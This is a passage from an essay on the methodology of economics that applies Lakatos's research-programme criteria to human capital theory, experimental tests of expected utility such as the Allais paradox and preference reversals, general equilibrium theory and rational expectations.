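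This matters in the dispute over the theory of the firm, where Lester relied partly on questionnaires posted to businessmen. He and Machlup disagreed, among other things, about whether the answers to such questionnaires reveal how managers decide. Depending on whether one trusts the questionnaires, the answers are evidence against profit maximisation or evidence that businessmen are bad at describing their own decisions. Hands applied the same point to the appraisers, arguing that a historian who believes in research programmes will select and describe episodes accordingly, so the history of economics can't provide a neutral test of Lakatos's method either.

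### Blaug on paradigms, schooling and tests

Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, did more than anyone except Latsis to spread Lakatos's ideas among economists. His essay comparing Lakatos with Kuhn appeared in 1975 and again in the Nafplion volume. Kuhn had argued in 1962 that scientists in a mature field normally work within a single paradigm, a shared framework of theory and exemplary results, until anomalies build up and a revolution replaces it. Many economists liked the term "paradigm", but Blaug thought it was too vague and that Kuhn made scientific change seem too abrupt. Economists in the late nineteenth century took several decades to adopt the concept of marginal utility, and they usually had more than one school to choose from.

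Lakatos's scheme allows rival programmes to coexist for a long time, and it lets a historian ask whether people had good reasons to switch between them. Kuhn had compared a change of paradigm to a conversion. Blaug argued that the economists who went over to Keynes after 1936 acted rationally, because they left a degenerating programme for a progressive one. The ability to judge such switches is an attractive feature of the method, but Blaug's argument depends on showing that Keynes's theory predicted novel facts. Mass unemployment is not a novel fact in the stricter senses of the term, since everyone already knew about it and Keynes wrote the *General Theory* to explain it.

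Blaug's most detailed appraisal of this period was a 1976 survey of human capital theory, which he later reprinted in *The Economic Value of Education*. The theory treats schooling as an investment. Students give up earnings now because education will make them more productive, and employers will pay for the extra output. Under the rival screening hypothesis, employers use education to identify who was already productive.

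Michael Spence showed in 1973 how this could work even if students learned nothing useful. Suppose able workers produce 2 units a year and others produce 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. They pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of college and 1 to everyone else. A year of college costs an able student ½ and any other student 1, because the others find the work harder. An able student enrols if 2 − y/2 is greater than 1, which means y is below 2. The others stay away if 2 − y is less than 1, which means y is above 1. If employers ask for a year and a half, only the able enrol, and employers see their belief about graduates confirmed every year.

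Both theories predict that graduates earn more, so finding that they do doesn't favor either theory. A better test would look at self-employed people, such as independent shopkeepers, who have no employer to impress. If education makes people more productive, it should raise their earnings too. But a diploma may also impress customers and banks, and people who choose self-employment may differ from those who don't. Economists on either side can usually reconcile an awkward result with their theory by adding an auxiliary assumption.

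Blaug concluded that human capital theory was showing signs of degeneration. Its supporters kept adding ad hoc assumptions to explain poor results and repeating the same calculation of the returns to education on new data. He expected the programme to fade gradually into a wider theory of signalling. In 1995 Weiss, an economist at Boston University, argued almost the reverse, that models of screening and signalling are best seen as extensions of human capital models. Economists still disagree about how much of the return to education each explanation accounts for, partly because the two effects are hard to separate in the data.

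Blaug compared two rival programmes, whereas most of Lakatos's followers in economics, Mäki observes, examined one at a time. But Blaug's rivals are much more alike than Latsis's. Spence's students and employers optimise as carefully as anyone in human capital theory, so the hard core of rational choice would have survived whichever side won. The appraisal therefore provides evidence about one application of the axioms but very little about the axioms themselves.

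In *The Methodology of Economics* (1980), Blaug extended the criticism to the whole profession. He wrote that economists preach falsification but seldom practise it. They say that a theory must risk being wrong, but then they look for data that agree with the theory and report the agreement as a success, without asking whether another theory would have predicted the same thing. He found much the same habit in most of the fields he examined, which included consumer theory, the theory of the firm, general equilibrium and trade theory.

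The law of demand shows why agreement with the data may be such weak evidence for a theory. Nearly all of the thousands of demand curves that economists have estimated slope downwards, as consumer theory leads one to expect. But Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random would produce the same result. If each has £100 and spends a random share of it on bread, on average they spend £50, and at a price of p pounds they buy 50/p loaves. Doubling the price halves the quantity, even though none of the shoppers has consistent preferences. Market data of this kind, however much of it agrees with the theory, doesn't test whether individuals obey the theory's axioms. Testing that requires observing the same person make several choices under controlled conditions.

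## Expected utility theory under experimental test, 1979–1994

Two choices by the same person are enough to test expected utility theory if the options are well chosen. Allais devised the most famous pair in 1952. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of francs.

- A: 100 for certain.
- B: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
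- C: 100 with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A because it is certain. They also choose D, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices:

A ≻ B requires u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

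D ≻ C requires 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

These contradict each other. To see how the independence axiom is involved, imagine that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

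Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. Leonard Savage, whose answers to Allais had violated the theory, used a table like this in 1954 to explain why he had decided his answers were a mistake.

### From norm to description

Allais intended the example as an objection to expected utility as a standard of rationality. In May 1952 he had spent six days at a conference in Paris arguing with Savage and Paul Samuelson, who defended the theory. According to Mongin, who studied the proceedings, the three hardly disagreed about how people behave. Samuelson said the theory did little to explain real people's behaviour and defended it only as a norm. Savage did not protest when Allais said the theory did not apply to real people. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained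 attempt to discuss it as an empirical generalisation.

Allais thought that rationality in the abstract requires only that a person's preferences form an ordering, that he use objective probabilities where they exist, and that he respect stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that prize or something better. These requirements don't imply independence. To find out whether rationality requires more, Allais proposed looking at people whom we have other reasons to consider rational, and he claimed that very prudent people choose A and D.

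Some historians say that economists began to treat expected utility as a norm only after the evidence had gone against it. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, describes a continuing dispute about this "normative turn". Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, present Savage's normative theory as a response to empirical failures such as the one in Allais's example. Mongin's evidence indicates that Samuelson did not retreat to a norm because of that example, since he had given up the descriptive claim before Allais circulated the example. Savage's case is less clear, because he and Friedman had defended the theory as a description in 1948. Whatever participants conceded at the conference, other economists went on using expected utility to explain insurance and investment, so the descriptive theory still needed defending.

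For a long time, few people tested expected utility theory with Allais's example. Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and analysed 101 replies, but he did not publish the results until 1979, when he reported that 46% violated the theory on this pair of choices. Five studies published between 1968 and 1979 found violations in 27% to 61% of subjects. The highest figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had carefully tuned the prizes and probabilities. Mongin puts most of the other results between 27% and 42%, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that 17 of the 29 subjects in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky made Allais's choices. Mongin dates the purely empirical reading of the paradox to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper.

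Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the numbers more systematically in 1979. People still violated the theory in some cases where no option was certain, so the attraction of certainty cannot fully explain the violations. They also studied another of Allais's patterns, the common ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but when both chances are divided by four, most prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Experimenters generally found more violations with this pattern than with Allais's more famous pair.

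Even after these replications, Duhem's problem remained. To show that choosing A and D violates independence, one must describe B as a two-stage lottery, with an 89% chance of 100 and an 11% chance of entering a further lottery. This assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery the same as its one-stage equivalent, and the experiments do not show whether that assumption or independence has failed. Most decision theorists blamed independence. Mongin suspects that the most influential reason was that alternatives were easier to develop mathematically if theorists kept the assumption about two-stage lotteries.

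In his 1997 survey, Mongin still thought theorists had been right to give up independence and keep the other axioms along with stochastic dominance, which he called a "hard core postulate" of decision theory. If he is right, independence, the axiom that gives expected utility its formula, was more expendable than the general idea of ordered preferences. A Lakatosian could reasonably complain that theorists decided where the hard core ended only after seeing which part was in trouble.

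### Preference reversals

Preference reversals threatened the assumptions that decision theorists wanted to keep. In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that the prices people put on gambles depended mainly on the size of the prizes, while their choices between gambles depended more on the chance of winning. They inferred that they could construct pairs of bets in which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and in 1971 they reported that they had done so. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one.

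The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used the following pair, among others.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose Ann chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but says the safe bet is worth $3.50 to her and the long shot $6. If she means it, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and is indifferent between $3.50 and the safe bet. A dealer could sell her the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.50, leaving her with no bet and $2.50 less.

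In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) said openly that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They wrote that the psychologists' data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They listed a dozen or so possible explanations for the data and set up their experiments to rule out as many as they could.

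- Subjects might not think hard about imaginary money. Grether and Plott therefore had one group answer without incentives and another play for real money.
- Subjects who win early might become more willing to take risks. In the paid group, one decision drawn at random at the end determined the payment, so nobody grew richer along the way.
- Subjects might be indifferent between the bets and pick one arbitrarily. Grether and Plott let them say that they did not care.
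- People used to bargaining might ask for more than a bet is worth to them. After a subject named a price, the experimenters drew an offer at random. If it was at least as high as the price, the subject sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played it. Overstating the price could then only lose good offers. In a further experiment, some subjects named an amount of money that they found exactly as good as the bet, with no mention of selling.
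- Subjects might distrust psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving them. Grether and Plott recruited from classes in economics and political science.

When unpaid subjects chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. With real money, the figure rose to 70%. When subjects chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 11% of the time without pay and 13% with it. If the subjects had just been careless, the two kinds of reversal would probably have been closer to equally common.

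Grether and Plott accepted that they had failed to explain the effect away but did not recommend giving up preference theory, because no available alternative covered nearly as wide a range of behaviour. This is close to Lakatos's view that scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one.

In the late 1980s, Charles Holt, and then Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, offered a subtler defence. They pointed out that the random draws used to elicit prices turn the experiment into a larger lottery. If subjects violate independence, the price they name for a bet may not be the amount they find as good as the bet. Their preferences might then be transitive, and preference reversals would be another result of violating independence, which theorists had already accepted that people do. This was a good protective move because it implied that reversals should disappear under a procedure that did not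 rely on independence.

In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by using the stated prices only to rank the bets. If the experimenters drew a pricing question for payment, subjects played whichever bet they had priced higher. Reversals persisted. They also asked subjects to choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the two bets' prices. In Ann's case the sum might be $5. If she took the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, her choices alone would be intransitive. If she took $5 over the long shot, which she had priced at $6, she had overpriced it. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from intransitive choices, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

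Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main assumption to fail was "procedure invariance", the assumption that two sensible ways of asking about a preference will get the same answer. Economists had seldom listed it among the axioms, though all the axioms depend on it. If Ann's ranking of two bets depends on whether we ask her to choose between them or to name a price for each, she has no single ordering to which completeness and transitivity could apply.

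Later work found conditions that made reversals less common. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with subjects in much the way the dealer trades with Ann, and most subjects stopped reversing after losing money a few times. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) examined the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. According to Collins and James (2015), the phenomenon had survived Grether and Plott's variations of method before Cox and Grether succeeded in reducing it. People may therefore become more consistent when they trade repeatedly in a market and learn the outcome each time. This gives economists some reason to keep assuming consistent preferences on a stock exchange, but less reason when someone chooses a pension once.

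Daniel Hausman and Philippe Mongin compared economists' responses to preference reversals with their earlier responses to full-cost pricing. In 1939, the Oxford critics Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had reported that most of the businessmen they interviewed set prices by adding a customary margin to average cost, instead of calculating the most profitable price. Economists kept the assumption of maximisation in both disputes. But those who disliked the Oxford interviews could question the answers, as with Lester's questionnaires, or reply that the customary margin happens to rise and fall with demand, and further interviews could not easily settle either point. Several economists who suspected that low stakes caused preference reversals tested this by raising the stakes, so their defence of maximisation produced new evidence, including some they did not welcome.

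Hausman argued in 1992 that economists resisted the psychologists' explanations less because they ignored data than because they believed economics should have one theory covering the whole subject, and they found an account of how people price gambles too narrow. This may well explain why theorists put so much effort into general formulas for choice under risk.

### The new formulas

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, changes the expected-utility formula in two places. It replaces final wealth with gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and it weights losses more heavily than equal gains. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight g(p), which is typically larger than p when p is small. The value of a simple lottery is then

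g(p₁)v(x₁) + g(p₂)v(x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are gains or losses and v is their value to the person. The theory gives up independence, because the weights need not change in proportion to the probabilities.

The formula also allows violations of stochastic dominance. Suppose that g(0.1) = 0.15 and g(0.2) = 0.22, and that the value of a gain is its amount in pounds. A 20% chance of £100 is worth 0.22 × 100 = 22. A 10% chance of £100 together with a separate 10% chance of £99 is worth 0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 99 = 29.85, though it is plainly the worse lottery. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people first look over the options and discard any they notice are dominated. Many economists found this unsatisfactory because the extra step was there to remove an unwanted consequence.

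John Quiggin found a neater solution in 1982. In his rank-dependent utility, the weight of a prize depends on its rank among the other prizes. We start with the utility of the worst prize, which the person is sure to equal or beat, and add each step up to a better prize, weighted by the chance of getting at least that far:

U = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + w(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The prizes run from worst to best, P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or better, and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. With the same weights as before, the worse of the two lotteries now has a value of 0.22 × 99 + 0.15 × 1 = 21.93, which is correctly just below the better lottery's 22.

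The formula also accommodates Allais's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires that 1 − w(0.99) exceed w(0.11) − w(0.10), so that one percentage point matters more near certainty than near 10%. For example, suppose u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, and w(0.10) = 0.17, w(0.11) = 0.18 and w(0.99) = 0.95. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.984, while C is worth 0.18 and D is worth 1.2 × 0.17 = 0.204, so the person chooses A and D. Someone with the same utilities and undistorted probabilities would choose B and D.

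Several other theories appeared at about the same time.

| Theory | What it gives up | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (1979) | Independence, and stochastic dominance when people fail to notice it | A reference point, a value function for gains and losses, and decision weights |
| Rank-dependent utility (1982) | Independence, though it keeps a weaker version | A function that weights the chance of doing at least as well as each prize |
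| Mark Machina's generalised expected utility (1982) | Independence | Utilities that vary smoothly with the lottery under consideration |
| Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory (1982) | Transitivity, and stochastic dominance in some cases | A function that compares each prize with what the rejected option would have paid |

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's idea in cumulative prospect theory, which satisfies stochastic dominance and keeps the reference point. Their usual version has five parameters to estimate. Two describe how quickly sensitivity diminishes as gains and losses grow, one describes the extra weight given to losses, and two describe how people distort probabilities for gains and for losses. A comparable version of expected utility theory has one parameter, for attitude to risk.

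### Did the changes predict anything?

All four theories can accommodate the choices Allais described, but their designers knew about those choices, so by Lakatos's standards each theory should be judged on its other predictions. Most of the designers did not present their work in Lakatos's terms, so applying his tests to it is a reconstruction.

Mongin argued in his 1997 survey that Machina's theory and rank-dependent utility generalise expected utility by assuming less. They permit Allais's choices but don't imply them, so by the usual standards they don't explain them. He contrasted them with relativity, which is more general than Newton's mechanics because it implies Newton's results, approximately, at low speeds. A theory of choice with a free weighting function cannot predict when people will obey expected utility.

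This criticism is correct when the function is left free, but theorists often restricted its shape. Machina proposed that people become more averse to risk as the lotteries they face improve, a hypothesis called "fanning out" because of how it looks on a diagram. In Allais's first choice both options are excellent, so people play safe, and in the second both are poor, so they gamble. Machina showed that the same hypothesis accounted for the common ratio effect and two further anomalies. Those anomalies were already known, but the hypothesis also had implications for lotteries that nobody had tried. Some of these were false, since with certain lotteries people became less averse to risk as the prospects improved. Theorists then considered "mixed fanning", with more risk aversion in some regions and less in others, which fitted the results better partly because the results had suggested it.

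Rank-dependent utility also faced a direct test. It keeps independence only for pairs of lotteries in which replacing a shared outcome leaves the ranking of the prizes unchanged, so people should violate independence less often in those cases. In 1994 Peter Wakker, Ido Erev and Elke Weber tested this prediction with new lotteries that differed from the classic examples. They had expected the weaker axiom to do better than ordinary independence, but it did not. By Lakatos's standards, the move to rank-dependent utility was theoretically progressive but, at least in this experiment, not empirically progressive.

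Regret theory made a more surprising prediction. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn is equally likely to be red, blue or green, and three bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| G | £20 | £0 | £10 |
| H | £10 | £20 | £0 |

Suppose three bets, F, G and H, offer the same chances of the same prizes but pay them on different colours. Expected utility theory implies indifference between them. But G beats F by £20 on red and loses by only £10 on each of the other colours, so a person will prefer G to F if large regrets matter disproportionately. By the same reasoning she will prefer H to G and F to H, so regret theory predicts both a cycle and its direction. In 1991 Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer reported that cycles tended to run in the predicted direction. This looked like a novel fact in a fairly strong sense, because the rival theories gave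 no reason to expect it. But in 1993 Starmer and Sugden found that much of the evidence for regret effects might instead come from the way the bets were displayed. People seem to give a prize more weight when a table splits its chance between two events than when it shows the same total chance as one event.

Prospect theory did better once researchers applied it beyond gambling. If losses weigh more than gains, people should demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, even when no risk is involved. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the class trade. Since the mugs were handed out at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands. No more than four did in any round, and the typical owner asked for about twice what the typical buyer offered. Researchers had noticed similar gaps in surveys since the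 1970s, but Kahneman and Tversky had not used them to construct the 1979 theory, and standard theory gave little reason to expect so large a gap for a mug. The gap therefore counts as novel in two of the usual senses. It supports the extra weight on losses but provides no evidence for the decision weights that prospect theory uses to accommodate Allais.

The psychologists' account of preference reversals has perhaps the best record. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they found them. Tversky and colleagues later explained them by "scale compatibility", meaning that people attend more to amounts of money when their answer must also be an amount of money. The same effect should occur with riskless payments, and they found that people might choose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but put a higher price on the later payment. This second, independent fact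 is outside the scope of the theories designed for gambles, so it meets Carrier's criterion. However, scale compatibility does not cover most of the subjects to which economists apply expected utility.

### Which theories earned their parameters

In the 1980s theorists were producing alternatives to expected utility faster than experimenters could compare them. Camerer remarked in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989) that there was plenty of evidence against expected utility but little that distinguished between its successors. Two papers in the November 1994 issue of *Econometrica* tested which of the theories were worth their added complexity.

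Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, combined 23 data sets containing several thousand choices. Earlier researchers had usually counted how many subjects' answers agreed with each theory, which favours any theory vague enough to allow most answers. Camerer and Harless also used the pattern of answers that disagreed. They assumed that each subject has a true pattern of preferences that the theory allows, and makes a mistake on each choice with probability e.

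In Allais's example, expected utility allows only two patterns, A with C and B with D. If subjects err on each choice independently with probability e, someone whose true pattern is A with C will answer A and D with probability (1 − e)e, by getting only the second choice wrong. Someone whose true pattern is B with D will answer A and D with probability e(1 − e), by getting only the first choice wrong. Both types also have probability e(1 − e) of answering B and C. So if expected utility is true and subjects merely make mistakes, the two violations should be equally common, however many subjects there are of each type. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, about 44% of subjects chose A and D and about 7% chose B and C, a difference that random mistakes of this kind can't explain.

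For each theory, Camerer and Harless estimated the error rate and the share of subjects with each permitted pattern, choosing the values that made the observed answers most probable. They then weighed the improvement in fit against the number of patterns the theory allowed. A theory that allows all four patterns in Allais's example would fit perfectly but exclude nothing. Four theories offered the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity. From most permissive to most restrictive, they were mixed fanning, prospect theory, expected utility, and maximising the average amount of money. Rank-dependent utility was not among them, despite its popularity among theorists.

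The ranking depended heavily on which gambles experimenters had used. Expected utility fitted better when both gambles in a pair had the same possible prizes, and poorly when they did not. In Allais's first choice, for instance, A has one possible outcome and B has three. Experimenters had often concentrated on such choices because the theory predicted them poorly, so a count of violations in the literature probably exaggerates how often people violate the theory in general.

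Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to make the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. They estimated expected utility and a range of alternatives for each person separately instead of pooling the data. They then used likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike criterion to judge whether the more complex formulas fit enough better to justify their extra parameters. In a standard likelihood-ratio test, one extra parameter has to raise the logarithm of the probability of the data by about 1.92 to be significant at the 5% level. The Akaike criterion, which ranks the theories, requires a rise of 1 for each extra parameter.

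For roughly four in ten of the subjects, no alternative was significantly better than expected utility. For the rest, at least one was, but which one varied between subjects. Hey and Orme concluded that, for many subjects, several of the generalisations had not been shown to be better than expected utility. They were tempted to describe behaviour as expected utility plus noise. The noise was considerable, since people changed their answers to about a quarter of the questions when asked a second time. With that much inconsistency, it would be hard to show a clear advantage for even a correct theory from a hundred choices.

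The two papers conflict less than they may seem to, because Camerer and Harless included many experiments designed to expose violations, while Orme and Hey looked at a broader set of gambles and required an improvement for each person separately. Expected utility can be badly wrong about Allais's example and still be a good approximation for many other choices. But neither method measures progress in Lakatos's sense, which requires predicting new kinds of fact. Penalising a theory for its parameters discourages accommodation, but the Akaike criterion only estimates how well a fitted theory would predict more choices of the same kind.

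### Verdicts on expected utility itself

Nobody in this period seems to have given expected utility theory a full Lakatosian appraisal like the one Latsis gave the theory of the firm. Mongin came closest in a 1988 paper on Duhem's problem, where he found that Machina's generalised theory, a successor to expected utility, met neither Popper's nor Lakatos's criteria of progress. In his 1997 survey, he added that the same was probably true of rank-dependent utility, another successor. He did not treat these verdicts as final. In 2019 he cited the 1988 paper among works claiming that the move beyond expected utility had been both theoretical and empirical progress, so he evidently thought that theories could make progress without meeting Lakatos's criteria.

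A retrospective Lakatosian verdict depends on what one puts in the hard core. If independence belongs there, expected utility as a description of individual choice was degenerating by 1994. Its defenders had mostly blamed violations on incentives, confusion or experimental procedure, and few of their explanations had led to new facts that favoured the theory. If the hard core contains only ordered preferences and dominance, the programme looks healthier, because it produced new theories with testable consequences. But most of the confirmed surprises came from psychologists, who were willing to give up more than independence. There was no agreed successor. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer 2000) praised the field's unusually rich interaction between theory and evidence, but found it hard to say whether the field had produced a serious contender to replace expected utility.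 The answer depends on how one weighs accuracy against simplicity and ease of use.

An explicit verdict of degeneration came much later, in 2013, when Atanasov argued in *Toward Global Neoclassical Economics* that expected utility theory, as the core of neoclassical economics, was in "relative degeneration" in Lakatos's sense. His main argument is Mongin's, that theorists had weakened the axioms to admit the anomalies without explaining them. He adds that neoclassical economics failed to predict the global economic crisis. That is much weaker evidence, because a theory of how one person chooses between lotteries doesn't predict when banks will fail without many further assumptions. Like Latsis, he doesn't measure the progress of any rival programme.

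Atanasov reports that in 1989 the psychologist Ward Edwards brought leading researchers from all camps together in Santa Cruz, California. Edwards asked them whether maximising expected utility, with subjective probabilities, was the right rule for making decisions under uncertainty, and whether the evidence showed that people do not follow it. They all answered yes to both questions.

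## The defence of economics and the retreat from Lakatos, 1985–1994

Experiments with gambles show how individuals choose, but most economists in the 1980s studied markets, and some thought Lakatos's standards favoured that work. E. Roy Weintraub of Duke University made the most detailed case. In *Appraising General Equilibrium Analysis*, Weintraub (1985) asked whether general equilibrium analysis adds to economists' knowledge or wastes their effort. He answered more fully in a book published the same year. Hands (2001), in *Reflection without Rules*, considers that book arguably the most significant study in the literature on Lakatos and economics.

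General equilibrium theory was hard to defend by Lakatos's standards. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved its central result, that under certain conditions there is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. The proof doesn't identify those prices or predict anything else that could be observed. Weintraub replied that it was never supposed to. In his view, the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie model belongs to the hard core of a much larger research programme, which he called neo-Walrasian after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras.

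### How a hard core hardens

Weintraub's hard core consists of six propositions:

1. Economic agents exist.
2. They have preferences over outcomes.
3. Each optimises independently, subject to constraints.
4. They make their choices in markets that affect one another.
5. They have full relevant knowledge.
6. Observable outcomes are coordinated, so economists must discuss them with reference to equilibrium.

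Under the programme's heuristics, economists assume that agents optimise and avoid disequilibrium, predict how equilibria change, and keep irrational behaviour out of their theories.

Lakatos had said that a hard core takes time to form, and Weintraub thought the history of the existence proofs showed one forming. That history began in Vienna in the early 1930s, when Abraham Wald and Karl Schlesinger worked on the problem in Karl Menger's seminar, and ended with a 1971 book by Arrow and Frank Hahn. The six propositions stayed fixed, but economists learned to interpret them precisely enough that they fitted together.

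A small example shows why this took work. Clara has 8 loaves and 2 cheeses, and Dan has 4 loaves and 4 cheeses. A loaf costs £1 and a cheese costs £p. Each wants to hold half their wealth in bread and half in cheese, so together they want (12 + 6p)/2 loaves. There are 12 loaves, so the bread market clears when p = 2. At that price they also want 6 cheeses, which is the number they have.

Now suppose each wants as many items as possible of a single kind, no matter which, and has no use for the other kind. If a cheese costs more than £1, they both want only bread, and if it costs less, they both want only cheese. At exactly £1, Clara can afford 10 items and Dan can afford 8, so together they want 0, 8, 10 or 18 loaves, but never 12. No price clears the market, even though both have complete and transitive preferences and optimise perfectly. To prove that an equilibrium exists, economists had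 to assume more about preferences, for instance that people don't prefer extremes to mixtures.

Weintraub wanted to judge this work as mathematics, and he took his standard from Lakatos's earlier book *Proofs and Refutations*, which describes how mathematicians improve a conjecture by looking for counterexamples. Its main example is the conjecture that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians responded by working out which solids the conjecture covers, and understood solids better as a result. Weintraub thought the existence proofs had made progress of this kind.

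Weintraub therefore proposed judging work on the hard core by mathematical standards and work on the protective belt by Lakatos's usual tests of theoretical and empirical progress. The protective belt includes demand theory, human capital theory and the theory of how tariffs protect an industry. In his view, anyone who asks whether the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie model is falsifiable is simply confused.

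He is right that no observation can refute a theorem. But the model interests economists more than most theorems do because they hope it describes something about real markets. They can't establish whether it does through good mathematics alone, so a lot depends on the protective belt.

### Consolation for economists

In *Lakatosian Consolations for Economics* (1986), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg observed that Lakatos was replacing Friedman as the usual justification for neoclassical economics. Economists who wrote about method had given up Friedman's view that only predictions matter, more because they had found something better than because they had decided it was false. According to Weintraub's 1987 comment on the article, Rosenberg also charged that economists were embracing Lakatos just as philosophers were abandoning him, and that Lakatos's method seemed to allow work that was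 neither tested nor testable to count as scientific.

An economist may be right to accept a method even if he accepts it because it is comforting, but Rosenberg also objects to how the method works. Whoever reconstructs a programme decides what to put in its hard core, and whatever is in the core is no longer tested against evidence. If a critic objects that a model predicts nothing, a defender can respond by moving the model into the core.

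Weintraub (1988), in *The neo-Walrasian program is empirically progressive*, took up Rosenberg's objection that the real issue was the role of theories in the protective belt. His evidence was the record of applied theories, and his argument depends on the positive heuristic to connect them to the core. An economist who wants to know how families will respond to higher evening electricity prices assumes that they optimise, works out how their consumption should change, and checks the prediction against their bills. If enough such predictions succeed, the programme as a whole is making empirical progress.

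Such successes probably do not support general equilibrium theory in particular. The electricity study relies on households responding sensibly to prices, but not on a set of prices that clears every market in the economy. Some critics argued that the theories in the belt have no real connection with the hard core. Hands reports that others said Weintraub's idea of empirical progress had almost nothing to do with novel facts and could as easily have come from a positivist or a follower of Popper. In *Roy Weintraub's Studies in Appraisal*, Salanti (1991) wrote of general equilibrium theory's "patent lack" of the extra empirical content that Lakatos required.

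There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the core guides the belt very closely. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that assuming every consumer has well-behaved preferences places almost no restrictions on how a market's total demand responds to prices. Theorists can invent a population of perfectly rational consumers to match nearly any pattern of demand. To predict what a market will do, economists therefore have to add assumptions about how tastes and incomes are distributed, and their predictions depend mostly on these assumptions.

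Many of the people who had found Lakatos most useful, including Blaug, wanted rules that would make economists care more about evidence. Blaug thought general equilibrium theory was the worst case of economists solving logical puzzles for their own sake. If even this theory met Lakatos's standards, as Weintraub argued, the standards were little use for criticising anything else. Hands thinks Weintraub's book discouraged further Lakatosian studies for this reason, and also because Weintraub himself soon turned to a more historical and sociological approach.

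### Rational expectations

In his 1993 chapter, Hands named only three studies that seemed to have found novel facts in economics: Weintraub's 1988 paper, one by Rodney Maddock and one by Blaug. He warned that even these results depend on what "novel" means.

Maddock (1984), in *Rational Expectations Macrotheory*, studied a change within a research programme. In 1961 John Muth proposed that people's forecasts make the best use of the available information, so their errors are unpredictable. This assumption extends optimisation from what people buy to what they believe. Robert Lucas and others brought it into macroeconomics in the 1970s.

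The theory's best-known prediction is that central banks can't reliably reduce unemployment by creating more money. Suppose that output rises above its normal level by half a per cent for each percentage point of unexpected growth in the money supply:

output gap = ½ × (money growth − expected money growth)

Suppose an unexpected increase in money growth from 2% to 6% raises output 2% above normal. If the central bank makes this increase whenever unemployment is high, people who know the rule will expect 6%. Firms and workers will then raise prices and wages accordingly, and output will stay where it was. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* states this conclusion in its title and contrasts it with the common belief that such policies can revive a weak economy.

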